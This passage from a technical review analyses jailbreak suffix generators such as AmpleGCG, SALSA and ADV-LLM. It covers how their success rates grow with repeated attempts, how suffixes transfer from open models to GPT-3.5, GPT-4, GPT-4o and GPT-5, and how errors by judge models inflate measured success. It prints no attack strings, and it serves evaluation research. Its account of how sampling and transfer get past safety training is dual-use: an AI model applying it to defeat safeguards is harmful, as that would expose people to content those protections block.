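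The baseline does so badly mainly because it assigns a $p$ of exactly zero to any request with no successes in 100 attempts. A request with a $p$ of 3% has about a 5% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, and one with a $p$ of 0.5% has a 61% chance. An attacker who keeps trying will eventually break many such requests. The Beta model allows for this by using the other requests to estimate how many are hard but breakable.

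Of the attacks tested, ADV-LLM is the most relevant to suffix generators. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, its success rate at 1,000 attempts was 75.2%. Feng and colleagues' method predicted 74.3%, and the baseline predicted 63.4%. Against Llama-3.1-8B, ADV-LLM succeeded on nearly every request, so the success rate was easy for both methods to predict. The largest error of Feng and colleagues' method in any of the twelve combinations was about six percentage points.

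The same equation can estimate how many attempts an attack needs. In three cases where the attack took 484, 320 and 223 attempts to reach a 95% success rate, the predictions based on 200 attempts were 466, 382 and 197. These errors are larger in relative terms because the curve is nearly flat there, so a small error in the success rate produces a large error in the number of attempts.

### Does the power law hold?

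In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the exponent is fixed. The paper borrows a model from physics in which a trapped particle occasionally escapes over a barrier. Each request has a barrier of height $E$, and an attempt succeeds with a probability of about $e^{-E}$. Biroli assumes the heights are normally distributed across requests, so the $p_i$ follow a log-normal distribution instead of a Beta distribution.

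This makes extremely hard requests rarer. Under the Beta model, each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by the same factor, while under a log-normal distribution the factor keeps growing. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models tested, the fitted barriers have a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76, so a request of average difficulty has a $p$ of 1.2%. As a rough rule, requests with a $p$ below $1/N$ survive $N$ attempts. About 45% would therefore survive 100 attempts, 8% 1,000 attempts and 0.3% 10,000 attempts. The first tenfold increase divides the unbroken share by about six, and the next by about 25.

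Biroli tested the log-normal model on 400 AdvBench requests to two Qwen models. The fit used 300 answers to each of 100 random alterations per request, and the test was to predict the results of 10,000 alterations with one answer each. The log-normal model's predictions of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of 1.2. The Beta model's were off by a factor of 1.7 on the smaller Qwen model and 1.9 on the larger one. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. The log-normal model also predicted better than the Beta model under a stricter judge.

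The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Feng and colleagues extrapolated tenfold and measured errors in percentage points, while Biroli extrapolated from 100 alterations of each request to 10,000 and measured relative errors in the unbroken share. On the smaller Qwen model, the two approaches were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and differed only when fewer than one in a thousand requests remained unbroken. At that point, a twofold error is only about a tenth of a percentage point. A slowly changing exponent can look constant over a tenfold range, so the Beta model may be good enough for predicting 1,000 attempts from 100 and still fail at 10,000.

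The size of the test set limits both models. With a finite number of requests, the last request to survive eventually determines the curve, and its chance of surviving falls exponentially. Biroli argues that this explains earlier reports of a power law giving way to exponential decay. It also fits the exception that Schaeffer and colleagues found, Llama 3 8B, for which the attack broke every request within the available attempts. In a test with 100 requests, such as AmpleGCG's, the end of the curve depends on one or two of them.

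Both models also assume that every request would eventually produce a success if attacked enough times. The Beta and log-normal distributions give no weight to a $p$ of exactly zero, so their predicted success rates always approach 100% as the number of attempts grows. A test with 100 attempts per request cannot check that assumption, because a request with a $p$ of 0.01% would almost always produce no successes, the same result as a request with a $p$ of zero.

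Neither model applies to every suffix generator. Biroli's attempts added random noise to the model's numerical input or changed letters at random, and according to the paper, its framework does not describe iterative searches such as GCG. Both models could in principle describe SALSA, whose suffixes are independent draws from one distribution. They do not fit AmpleGCG with group beam search, because its later suffixes depend on the earlier ones and succeed less often.

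### Estimating the success rate from stored attempts

For any number of attempts up to the number already made, no model of difficulty is necessary. Suppose a developer has stored $M$ independent attempts on a request, of which $k$ succeeded, and wants to know the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts. Looking only at the first $N$ would waste the rest of the data. Putting $k/M$ into the simple formula uses all the data but on average gives too low a result. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which faced the same problem in measuring how often a model writes a working program, introduced a better estimate:

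$$1-\binom{M-k}{N}\bigg/\binom{M}{N}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose $N$ of the $M$ attempts, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose $N$ failed attempts. The estimate is therefore the share of selections that contain at least one success. If fewer than $N$ attempts failed, every selection contains a success and the estimate is 1.

The estimate is unbiased, or correct on average. Any $N$ of the independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. Averaging over every possible selection of $N$ attempts leaves the expected failure rate at this value and reduces the variance. Averaging the estimates for all requests then gives an unbiased estimate of ASR@N, however much the requests differ in difficulty. Researchers who measure code generation call this quantity pass@k, where $k$ is the number of attempts.

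The difference from the simple formula can be large. If two of 100 attempts succeed, the simple formula with a $p$ of 2% gives a 64% chance of success in 50 attempts. The unbiased estimate is

$$1-\frac{50\times 49}{100\times 99} = 75\%$$

SALSA's run with 100 suffixes on each of 100 requests involved up to 10,000 attempts. If Rajput and Subramanyam kept the verdict on each attempt and did not stop at the first success, that run could provide the whole curve. The figure for a single suffix would then be based on 10,000 attempts instead of 100, and the interval around 5% would be much narrower. The uncertainty from having only 100 requests would remain.

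The estimate cannot go beyond $M$ attempts, so Feng and colleagues needed a model to extrapolate from 100 to 1,000. It also requires independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses this and criticizes researchers who apply the formula to the separate tests that one program must pass, as if each test were a new attempt at writing the program.

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* covers a case closer to AmpleGCG's, in which one search produces a set of related attempts. The estimate is then a biased measure of what a new search would achieve, but it still gives the chance that a random selection from the stored attempts contains a success. For a list of 200 suffixes from group beam search, it would give the success rate of 50 chosen at random. A new run with 50 groups would instead produce the first 50 on the list, which have a higher average success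 rate than the rest.

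## Transfer to closed models: what the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o results show

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o have private weights, so researchers attack them with generators trained on suffixes that work on open models. Reported success rates range from 1% to 100%, depending mostly on the target model.

### AmpleGCG on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Liao and Sun trained a separate AmpleGCG generator for this test, using only suffixes that had worked on all four of its source models (Vicuna and Guanaco, in two sizes each). They attacked the June 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, using 50 of their 100 test requests, chosen at random. They judged the responses more strictly than in their tests on open models, adding a HarmBench classifier and GPT-4 as judges and checking the apparent successes by hand. Their baseline was a universal GCG search on the same four source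 models.

| Method | Suffixes per request | GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | GPT-4 (June 2023) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG, lowest loss | 1 | 6% | 12% | 0% |
| GCG, best from each step | 140 | 28% | 56% | 2% |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 74% | 92% | 6% |
| AmpleGCG | 400 | 80% | 98% | 12% |

With only 50 requests, each one counts for two percentage points. The 92% rate means 46 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 97%. The 6% rate on GPT-4 means three successes, with an interval of roughly 2% to 16%. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is far too large to be chance, but the methods' results on GPT-4 differ by only a few requests.

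A single suffix works on GPT-4 even more rarely than the percentages suggest. If all requests were equally hard and all attempts independent, 92% after 200 attempts would mean about one success in 80 attempts on GPT-3.5, while 12% after 400 would mean about one in 3,000 on GPT-4. At that rate, succeeding on half of the requests would take more than 2,000 attempts per request. Liao and Sun expect that more sampling would raise the success rate on GPT-4. That is plausible, since doubling the number of suffixes raised the rate from 6% to 12%, but three extra successes are weak evidence for a trend.

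Some of the test requests may not have been new to the generator, though nothing shows that this was the case. Liao and Sun checked the test set for overlap with the 318 requests used to train their Llama-2 and Vicuna generators, but they do not say whether the 140 requests used to train this generator also exclude the test set. Kumar and colleagues' figures for the same data imply that at least 14 of the 140 came from outside the 318. AdvBench has 202 requests outside the 318, and 100 of those are the test set.

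### More attempts, or a better generator?

Much of the improvement over a single GCG suffix comes from trying more suffixes. On the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, going from one GCG suffix to 140 raised the success rate from 12% to 56% without any generator. AmpleGCG reached 92% with 200 suffixes, but Liao and Sun did not compare the two methods at the same number of suffixes.

A rough calculation can fill part of this gap. The 140 GCG suffixes left 44% of requests unbroken. If every request were equally hard and every suffix an independent attempt, 200 suffixes of the same quality would leave

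$$0.44^{200/140} \approx 0.31$$

That is a success rate of 69%, and it would be lower if some requests are harder than others. So the 60 extra attempts explain at most about 13 points of the 36-point gap between GCG and AmpleGCG. For the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the same calculation gives 37% for 200 GCG suffixes, half of AmpleGCG's 74%.

The generator therefore seems to make a real difference on GPT-3.5, at least compared with one GCG search. But the 140 suffixes come from different steps of that search, so they resemble each other. Suffixes from several searches would be more varied and might do better than the calculation allows. AmpleGCG's training data had this variety because it came from a separate search for each of 140 requests. Here too, Liao and Sun did not test random suffixes from the training data as a control.

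It is also somewhat unclear how Liao and Sun scored the GCG baseline. They say they applied the stricter judging to the whole test, but Kumar and colleagues, who reprint some of the baseline figures, write that those figures come from Beaver-Cost alone and may be too high. If so, the generator's lead is larger than it appears.

There is too little GPT-4 data to compare the two methods. GCG succeeded on one request with 140 suffixes and AmpleGCG on three with 200, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

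Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, later gave both methods the same budget of 15 tries at each of 100 requests from JBB-Behaviors, another collection of harmful requests. They scored the answers with a HarmBench classifier.

| Attack, 15 tries per request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No suffix | 56% | 7% | 5% |
| GCG | 99% | 15% | 2% |
| AmpleGCG | 98% | 16% | 5% |

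Here the generator has no advantage over GCG on any of the three closed models. However, 15 tries are too few to show a generator's main strength, which is that it still produces different suffixes after a hundred samples. Luo and Han also count repeats of the same string towards the budget, so the 15 tries may include fewer than 15 different suffixes. Their result is compatible with the calculation for 200 suffixes, because a generator may add little to a short attack but a good deal to a long one.

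### The 99% figure

The abstract of the AmpleGCG paper reports a 99% success rate on "the latest GPT-3.5", meaning the January 2024 version. In the runs behind this figure, Liao and Sun added the same fixed phrase to the end of every suffix, which the abstract does not mention.

A success rate of 99% is also impossible with 50 requests, since 49 successes make 98% and 50 make 100%. The other success rates in this test are all even numbers, but both runs with the phrase on this version of GPT-3.5 have 99%. Liao and Sun do not explain how they computed this figure. They may have averaged two runs, tested all 100 requests or made a mistake, and the published details do not favour any of these explanations. Kumar and colleagues repeat the 99% and list AmpleGCG's result without the phrase as 93% instead of 92%, although they too describe a test with 50 requests.

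The arithmetic barely affects the conclusion about GPT-3.5, because AmpleGCG broke 49 of 50 requests with 400 suffixes and no added phrase (an interval of about 90% to almost 100%). But the 99% result does not hold for all closed models. The same generator with the same phrase broke only 6% to 8% of requests to GPT-4. On that model, the phrase made no difference with 200 suffixes and lowered the number of successes from six to four with 400.

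Liao and Sun compare the 99% with 90% on the June 2023 version and suspect that OpenAI's improvements to GPT-3.5 made it less safe. The later version was easier to attack in every run with GCG or AmpleGCG, but not with AutoDAN, which succeeded on one or two requests on the earlier version and none on the later one. Comparing two versions of one model cannot show what caused the change. More capable models are also not always easier to attack, since GPT-4 is more capable than GPT-3.5 and much harder to attack.

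### GPT-3.5 often complies without a suffix

A high success rate on GPT-3.5 is less impressive because the model does not reliably refuse harmful requests even without a suffix. Luo and Han sent each request five times without one, and GPT-3.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 46% of them. With 15, 36 and 80 tries, the figure rose to 56%, 63% and 67%. GPT-4o complied with 7% of requests after five tries and 11% after 80, and Claude Sonnet 4 with 5% and 9%.

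These numbers do not carry over directly to the AmpleGCG test, because Luo and Han used different requests and let the model's answers vary at random. In 2023, Zou and colleagues measured a success rate of only 1.8% for GPT-3.5 when they made each AdvBench request once. Still, none of the papers that introduce AmpleGCG, AmpleGCG-Plus and SALSA reports a baseline for a closed model with as many tries as the attack had.

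GPT-3.5, like Vicuna among the open models, is too easy a target for comparing generators. Rajput and Subramanyam report 98% for AmpleGCG-Plus and 99% for SALSA, with 100 suffixes each. The results on GPT-4 and GPT-4o are more informative.

### AmpleGCG-Plus and AdvPrompter on GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Kumar and colleagues attacked four GPT models with 50 requests and 200 suffixes per request. They counted a success only if a HarmBench classifier and a GPT-4 judge agreed that the attack had worked. AmpleGCG-Plus again learned from suffixes that worked on all four Vicuna and Guanaco models, but from about 200 times as many pairs as AmpleGCG. The team also tested AdvPrompter, which generates readable suffixes, on the two GPT-4o models.

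| Target model | AdvPrompter | AmpleGCG | AmpleGCG-Plus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | not tested | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | not tested | 6% | 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 4% | 20% | 24% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 4% | 16% | 18% |

The comparison between target models is the most reliable part of this table, because the generator, requests, judges and number of attempts stay the same. GPT-4o-mini, which replaced GPT-3.5 as OpenAI's small model, complied with a quarter as many requests as GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4o was not clearly more or less robust than GPT-4, since 18% and 12% correspond to only nine and six requests.

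AmpleGCG-Plus did better than AmpleGCG on every target, but by only three requests on GPT-4, two on GPT-4o-mini and one on GPT-4o. The abstract's claim that it "more than triples" success on GPT-4 refers to runs with the added phrase, in which AmpleGCG-Plus broke eleven requests (22%) and AmpleGCG three (6%). A gap that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time if the two generators were equally effective. But it is the largest of several gaps, and the same phrase slightly lowered AmpleGCG-Plus's success rate on GPT-4o-mini. The much larger training set may have improved transfer only slightly.

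AdvPrompter, which generates readable suffixes, broke two of the 50 requests on each GPT-4o model. Kumar and colleagues trained it against Vicuna-13B alone, while the gibberish suffixes for AmpleGCG-Plus had to work on four models. This difference, rather than readability, may explain why AmpleGCG-Plus transferred better. A fair test of readability would require training both generators against the same models.

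### SALSA, and why results from different papers disagree

Rajput and Subramanyam tested SALSA on GPT-4o with 100 requests and 100 suffixes per request, and it succeeded on 45% of the requests. In the same test, AmpleGCG-Plus succeeded on 1% when its training suffixes came only from Llama-2 and on 22% when they also came from Vicuna and Guanaco.

The three GPT-4o studies differ in almost everything that affects a success rate. The intervals below cover only the uncertainty from the limited number of requests.

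| Study | Source of the suffixes | Tries per request | Requests | Success on GPT-4o (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumar and colleagues | AmpleGCG | 200 | 50, AdvBench | 16% (8–29%) |
| Kumar and colleagues | AmpleGCG-Plus | 200 | 50, AdvBench | 18% (10–31%) |
| Rajput and Subramanyam | AmpleGCG-Plus, Llama-2 suffixes | 100 | 100, AdvBench | 1% (0–5%) |
| Rajput and Subramanyam | AmpleGCG-Plus, Vicuna and Guanaco added | 100 | 100, AdvBench | 22% (15–31%) |
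| Rajput and Subramanyam | Random picks from SALSA's training data | 100 | 100, AdvBench | 32% (24–42%) |
| Rajput and Subramanyam | SALSA | 100 | 100, AdvBench | 45% (36–55%) |
| Luo and Han | AmpleGCG | 15 | 100, JBB-Behaviors | 16% (10–24%) |

AmpleGCG has the same success rate on GPT-4o with 15 tries in one test as with 200 in another, probably because the tests measure different things. Luo and Han used different requests and required only one judge's verdict, and GPT-4o complied with 7% of their requests even without a suffix. If the tests were equivalent, the last 185 suffixes would have added nothing, which does not fit AmpleGCG's results on any other model.

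Rajput and Subramanyam used yet another judge, a safety classifier from OpenAI, and trained their own versions of AmpleGCG-Plus. They do not say which version of GPT-4o they attacked. SALSA's 45% should therefore be compared with the 22% from the same test, a gap well beyond chance, and not with the 18% from Kumar and colleagues.

Even in this test, each configuration was run only once. Rajput and Subramanyam repeated SALSA's attack five times on Llama-2-13b-chat but not on GPT-4o, because each repetition would have required another 10,000 paid responses. The spread on Llama-2 was only about one percentage point, but success there was close to 100%, which left little room for variation. At a success rate of 45%, the spread could be several times larger.

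### Why the source models matter

The jump from 1% to 22% for AmpleGCG-Plus is the clearest evidence that source models matter. The training suffixes had worked on a different set of models, while the target, the judge, the number of suffixes and the type of generator stayed the same. The amount of training data probably changed too, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of this size, because more data made little difference in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues.

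Source models may also account for much of SALSA's lead. Random picks from its training suffixes, which came from Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, succeeded on 32% of requests, compared with 22% for the better version of AmpleGCG-Plus and 45% for SALSA's generator. The 32% could differ from either figure by chance. The significance test that Rajput and Subramanyam report compares SALSA's generator with AmpleGCG-Plus, so it does not show that the generator improved on its own training data.

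They attribute the strength of these suffixes to the mix of three model families. They cannot confirm this from their data, because three-quarters of the suffixes come from Gemma 2 and they did not train a generator on each family alone. Gemma 2 suffixes might transfer well by themselves. The source models are also newer than Vicuna and Guanaco, so they may resemble GPT-4o more closely.

The usual explanation for transfer is that the models resemble each other, with Vicuna as the standard example. Its developers fine-tuned a LLaMA model on conversations with ChatGPT, so it learned to imitate the answers of an OpenAI model. It could also have picked up some of the same weaknesses, which would give a suffix that works on Vicuna a good chance of working on GPT-3.5.

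This account also fits the failure of AmpleGCG's Vicuna suffixes to transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat, although the two models have the same architecture and started from the same pretrained model. Liao and Sun suggest that later training explains the difference. Vicuna only learned to imitate ChatGPT's answers, while Meta put Llama-2-7B-Chat through repeated rounds of red teaming and reinforcement learning.

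Suffixes can transfer to GPT-3.5 without relying on Vicuna's link to ChatGPT. AmpleGCG-Plus reached 98% on GPT-3.5 with suffixes for Llama-2, and SALSA reached 99% without Vicuna among its source models. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 has weak defences, so suffixes from almost any source succeed if there are enough of them. The source does matter on GPT-4o. Adding Vicuna and Guanaco helped AmpleGCG-Plus a great deal there, but suffixes from three model families unrelated to ChatGPT did at least as well.

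Ranking targets from weak to strong is also not enough to predict transfer. Liao and Sun tested 257 universal GCG suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat on two other open models. At least one suffix worked for 93% of requests to Mistral-7B-Instruct, but only 19% of requests to Vicuna-7B. Vicuna is very vulnerable to suffixes made for it and is more closely related to Llama-2, which would suggest more transfer to Vicuna than to Mistral. Researchers still have to test models to find out which weaknesses they share.

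### Closed models from 2025 and later

Learned generators have very few published results on recent closed models. One is AmpleGCG's 5% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The rate was the same without a suffix, so there is no sign that the suffixes had any effect. In the same study, an attack that disguises the request as a different task succeeded on 60% of requests against the same model, though with 36 tries instead of 15. Luo and Han switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for these tests, so the results may differ from what ordinary users would see.

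Another result is the 75% success rate that Feng and colleagues measured for Sun and colleagues' generator, ADV-LLM, on GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. This is less impressive than it looks, because it took 1,000 tries per request and random changes to letters did even better. Many kinds of repeated attack apparently work on GPT-4.1-mini.

No published work appears to test a learned generator on GPT-5, any later OpenAI model, or any closed model released in 2026. SALSA dates from 2026, but its hardest target is GPT-4o, which was released in 2024. Its perfect scores on newer open models are weak evidence of how well it would work on closed ones.

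For newer models, the available evidence comes from suffixes found by search. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a universal GCG search on Vicuna-7B and tried the resulting suffix on four closed models. It succeeded on 30% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4% to Gemini 1.5 Flash, and none to GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 2 Flash. Their improved search raised the rate to 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only to 8% on GPT-4 Turbo and 4% on Gemini 2 Flash. These rates may overstate how well both methods work, because the test set included the 25 requests used in the search.

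GCG suffixes did no better on GPT-5. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on none of the requests, while the strongest method in that test reached 19%. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the study of instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, tested GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. These strings succeeded in 22% to 36% of attempts on larger Qwen models, but in less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

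GCG baselines vary so much between papers that none of these figures is precise. Xu and colleagues measured 0% on GPT-4 Turbo, but *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports success rates on the same model of 21% for transferred GCG suffixes and 42% when the requests come with supporting text. Without a suffix, the same requests succeeded 7% and 20% of the time, respectively, so much of the difference between the two papers may come from the requests and the judge.

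A 0% success rate for searched suffixes also doesn't predict how well generators will do. Liao and Sun's single GCG suffix also scored 0% on GPT-4, but 400 generated suffixes succeeded on 12% of the requests. If one in several thousand attempts succeeds, a test with one suffix and a few dozen requests will usually show 0%. The 2026 measurements show that individual suffixes transfer weakly to recent closed models. They don't show how well hundreds of suffixes per request would work, especially if the suffixes came from newer source models.

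Tests of that kind are getting harder to run and interpret. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* reports that in many of the failed attacks on GPT-5, the model began a harmful answer and a separate filter stopped it. A low success rate may therefore reflect the filter more than the model's own training. Luo and Han mostly avoided the most advanced closed models because pilot attacks on them almost never succeeded. They add that a provider may apply stricter filters to accounts it has flagged for repeated violations. An experimenter who sends 200 suffixes for each of 50 requests makes 10,000 attempts, so later attempts may face stricter filters than earlier ones.

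## How judges' mistakes grow with the number of attempts

ASR@N counts an attack on a request as successful if the judge marks any of the N responses as harmful, so a single mistake can turn a failure into a success. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful. A test with 200 suffixes per request would then show success on about 87% of requests even if no suffix worked.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate this in the same way as real successes. Let $f$ be the judge's false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses that it marks as harmful. If the mistakes are independent, the share of requests with at least one false success is

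$$1-(1-f)^N$$

| False-positive rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 87% |
| 4% | 4% | 34% | 87% | 98% | over 99% |

To keep false successes below 5% of requests with 200 attempts each, the judge could mislabel at most about one in 3,900 harmless responses.

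The opposite mistake, missing a real success, matters much less because the judge usually catches another one. If each suffix works 5% of the time and the judge misses a fifth of the successes, the formula still gives a success rate of 98% with 100 attempts, compared with 99% for a perfect judge.

Judges don't always make as many mistakes in real tests as the table suggests. Kumar and colleagues tried 200 suffixes on each of 100 requests to a defended version of Llama-2, and their two judges never both marked the same response as a success. They made no joint mistake in up to 20,000 responses, so the pair's false-positive rate on that model was probably below 0.02%.

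A judge's false-positive rate depends on what the failed responses look like. A good judge rarely mistakes a plain refusal for a success, but it often makes that mistake with rambling or off-topic answers. If 95% of failures are refusals that the judge always recognizes, and it wrongly marks 4% of the other failures as successes, its overall false-positive rate is 0.2%. With 200 attempts per request, that would still produce at least one false success on 33% of requests.

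### When the mistakes are correlated

Judges' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A model often gives similar answers to the same request, so a judge that overrates one of them will probably overrate the others, which concentrates the mistakes on fewer requests. For example, a judge that is wrong 10% of the time on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest still has an average false-positive rate of 1%. But 200 attempts per request then produce false successes on only 10% of requests, instead of the 87% expected if mistakes were independent and equally likely on every request.

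The Beta distribution that Feng and colleagues use for differences in difficulty can describe less extreme cases. With an average false-positive rate of 1%, the probability of at least one false positive in 200 attempts is 67% for $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 99$, but 27% for $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 9.9$. The average false-positive rate is therefore not enough to predict the error in ASR@N. Clustered mistakes are also harder to spot, because the affected requests have many apparent successes.

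Correlation between judges' mistakes, by contrast, makes false successes more common when two judges must agree. If two judges each make mistakes on 1% of harmless responses, independently, both are wrong on only 0.01%. With 200 attempts per request, requiring them to agree would cut the share of requests with a false success from 87% to 2%. If the second judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share stays at 87%.

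Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found that judges share weaknesses. They compared four automatic judges with human labels on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. A judge's accuracy fell much further on responses that the other three got wrong, in one case to 17%. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

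### Comparing the judges

Matching answers against a list of refusal phrases takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same answer, but it only checks whether the model refused. In Nguyen and colleagues' test with 100 answers to each unmodified request, the phrase list found a success for every request, a fine-tuned classifier for 80% of them, and the language-model judge for 50%. Some of the false successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

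The phrase list overcounted successes even more for an attack that translates requests into less common languages. It gave a success rate of 96% across three models, while the language-model judge gave 2.7%. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English.

Preference models, such as the Beaver-Cost model that Liao and Sun used for AmpleGCG, learn from people's choices between pairs of responses. The classifier in Nguyen and colleagues' study also learned from such comparisons. A model trained this way can recognize unpleasant text without detecting whether it fulfils the request. Their classifier gave the translation attack a 63% success rate, far higher than the language-model judge did. But it was not simply more lenient, because it found no successes in 150 cases of an attack based on nested fiction, while the language-model judge found 56.

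Dedicated classifiers and language-model judges receive the request along with the response. The HarmBench classifier is a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to recognize whether a response carries out a specified harmful behaviour. StrongREJECT asks a language model whether the response refuses ($r = 1$ if so, otherwise 0), and how specific ($s$) and convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

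$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges of these two kinds with human labels. On 400 responses that included refusals, the HarmBench classifier agreed with people 88% of the time and StrongREJECT 90%. The best judge, JADES, splits the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people 92% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 5.8%. On 330 responses without refusals, its false-positive rate was 3.9%.

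These results are good for judging single responses, but even 3.9% is far too high for ASR@100 if it applies to every failed attempt. The weakest judges did much worse. JailbreakBench's judge, which relies on one overall verdict from a language model, was wrong on more than a third of the responses it marked as successes in the second set.

People provide the reference labels, but they also disagree and need a clear definition of success. Mu counts partial successes as successes, as do Schwinn and colleagues, whose raters assessed whether the model tried to comply, not whether its instructions would work. A useless response can therefore be a real success under their definition.

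The near-chance accuracy in that study seems to contradict Mu's results, but the samples were very different. Schwinn and colleagues kept only responses that a version of StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful, so the easy refusals were gone. Of these 6,642 responses, people rated 1,437 (22%) as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but its counts and its description of the ratings both point to 22%.)

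Even a fairly accurate judge can produce such a low share. If 10 of 10,000 responses are harmful and the judge wrongly labels 0.4% of the rest as harmful, it will report about 40 false successes and at most 10 real ones. Some attacks in the study used up to 10,000 attempts per request.

This growth in mistakes affects comparisons between attacks. In one test, Schwinn and colleagues found that random changes to the letters of a request had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. In Feng and colleagues' test on GPT-4.1-mini, the same kind of attack overtook the suffix generator ADV-LLM as the number of attempts grew. Some of that gain could come from the judge's accumulated mistakes, but nobody has checked those responses by hand.

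### How much do stricter judges lower the results?

Kumar and colleagues scored both AmpleGCG generators on Llama-2-7B-Chat twice, first with Beaver-Cost alone and then requiring the HarmBench classifier to agree.

| Suffixes per request | AmpleGCG, one judge | AmpleGCG, both judges | AmpleGCG-Plus, one judge | AmpleGCG-Plus, both judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 93% | 81% | 96% | 90% |
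| 200 | 99% | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| 400 | 99% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

Using both judges instead of Beaver-Cost alone lowers AmpleGCG's success rate by 12 points with 100 suffixes and by nine with 200. AmpleGCG therefore keeps most of its success under the stricter test, but it needs 400 suffixes to match the 93% it reached with 100 under Beaver-Cost alone.

The gap between the success rates measured with one judge and with two narrows as the number of attempts grows. More attempts raise the chance of a real success, but also the chance that both judges make the same mistake. The published rates can't separate these effects, and they don't show which judge was right when the two disagreed.

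When Paulus and colleagues replaced the phrase list with StrongREJECT, AdvPrompter's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell by about 11 percentage points with one suffix and 15 with ten. These are relative falls of 32% and 17%, so extra attempts may have made up for some of the successes that StrongREJECT rejected.

A judge that is strict in one comparison can be lenient in another. Kumar and colleagues added the HarmBench classifier to remove false successes, but it was the more lenient of the two judges that Rajput and Subramanyam used on MaliciousInstruct. Weak-to-Strong, a competing attack, had a success rate of 65% under the HarmBench classifier and 28% under OpenAI's safety classifier. The gap for SALSA was only 12 points, so the choice of judge changed the size of SALSA's lead.

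### What SALSA's human study can support

Rajput and Subramanyam also asked people to rate successful attacks, because SALSA and AmpleGCG-Plus both reached 100% attack success on their Mistral model. They drew 20 AdvBench requests at random and, for each request, took one response from each method that the automatic judge had marked as a success. Four AI researchers rated all 40 responses from 1 to 5.

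| Average rating | AmpleGCG-Plus | SALSA | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance to the request | 3.62 | 4.62 | 1.00 |
| Harmfulness | 3.79 | 4.26 | 0.47 |
| Fluency | 3.65 | 4.26 | 0.61 |

The paper says that the gap was widest for harmfulness, but according to its own averages it was narrowest there.

Each average comes from 80 ratings, but only 20 different responses. Having four people rate each response reduces the noise in its score but adds no information about other responses. Rajput and Subramanyam do not report how much the scores varied between responses. If the standard deviation was one point, the 95% interval for the difference in harmfulness would run from about −0.2 to 1.1, ignoring any precision gained from using the same requests. The difference in relevance would still be clear.

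The study therefore gives some evidence that SALSA's successes answered these requests more directly, and weaker evidence that they were more harmful. It cannot show how often either method succeeds, because every response had already passed the judge. The researchers also don't report whether the raters knew which method produced each response.

The averages also don't show the judge's false-positive rate. AmpleGCG-Plus's 3.79 could mean that nearly all its responses were fairly harmful, or that 14 scored 5 and six scored 1. In the second case, 30% of the judge's successes would be false. Rajput and Subramanyam write that a considerable share of the baseline's successes engaged only loosely with the request or had little usable detail, but they don't say how large a share. The number of responses at each rating would have been more informative than the average.

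### Any success or repeated success

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) object that counting any success treats a prompt that works once in ten tries like one that works every time. They propose counting a prompt only if all $k$ of its verdicts are "harmful". If each verdict is independently "harmful" with probability $p$, the two measures are

$$\text{any of } N:\; 1-(1-p)^N \qquad\qquad \text{all of } k:\; p^k$$

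If each suffix works 5% of the time, 100 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one success, but ten attempts have almost no chance of all succeeding. Even a prompt that works 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten attempts.

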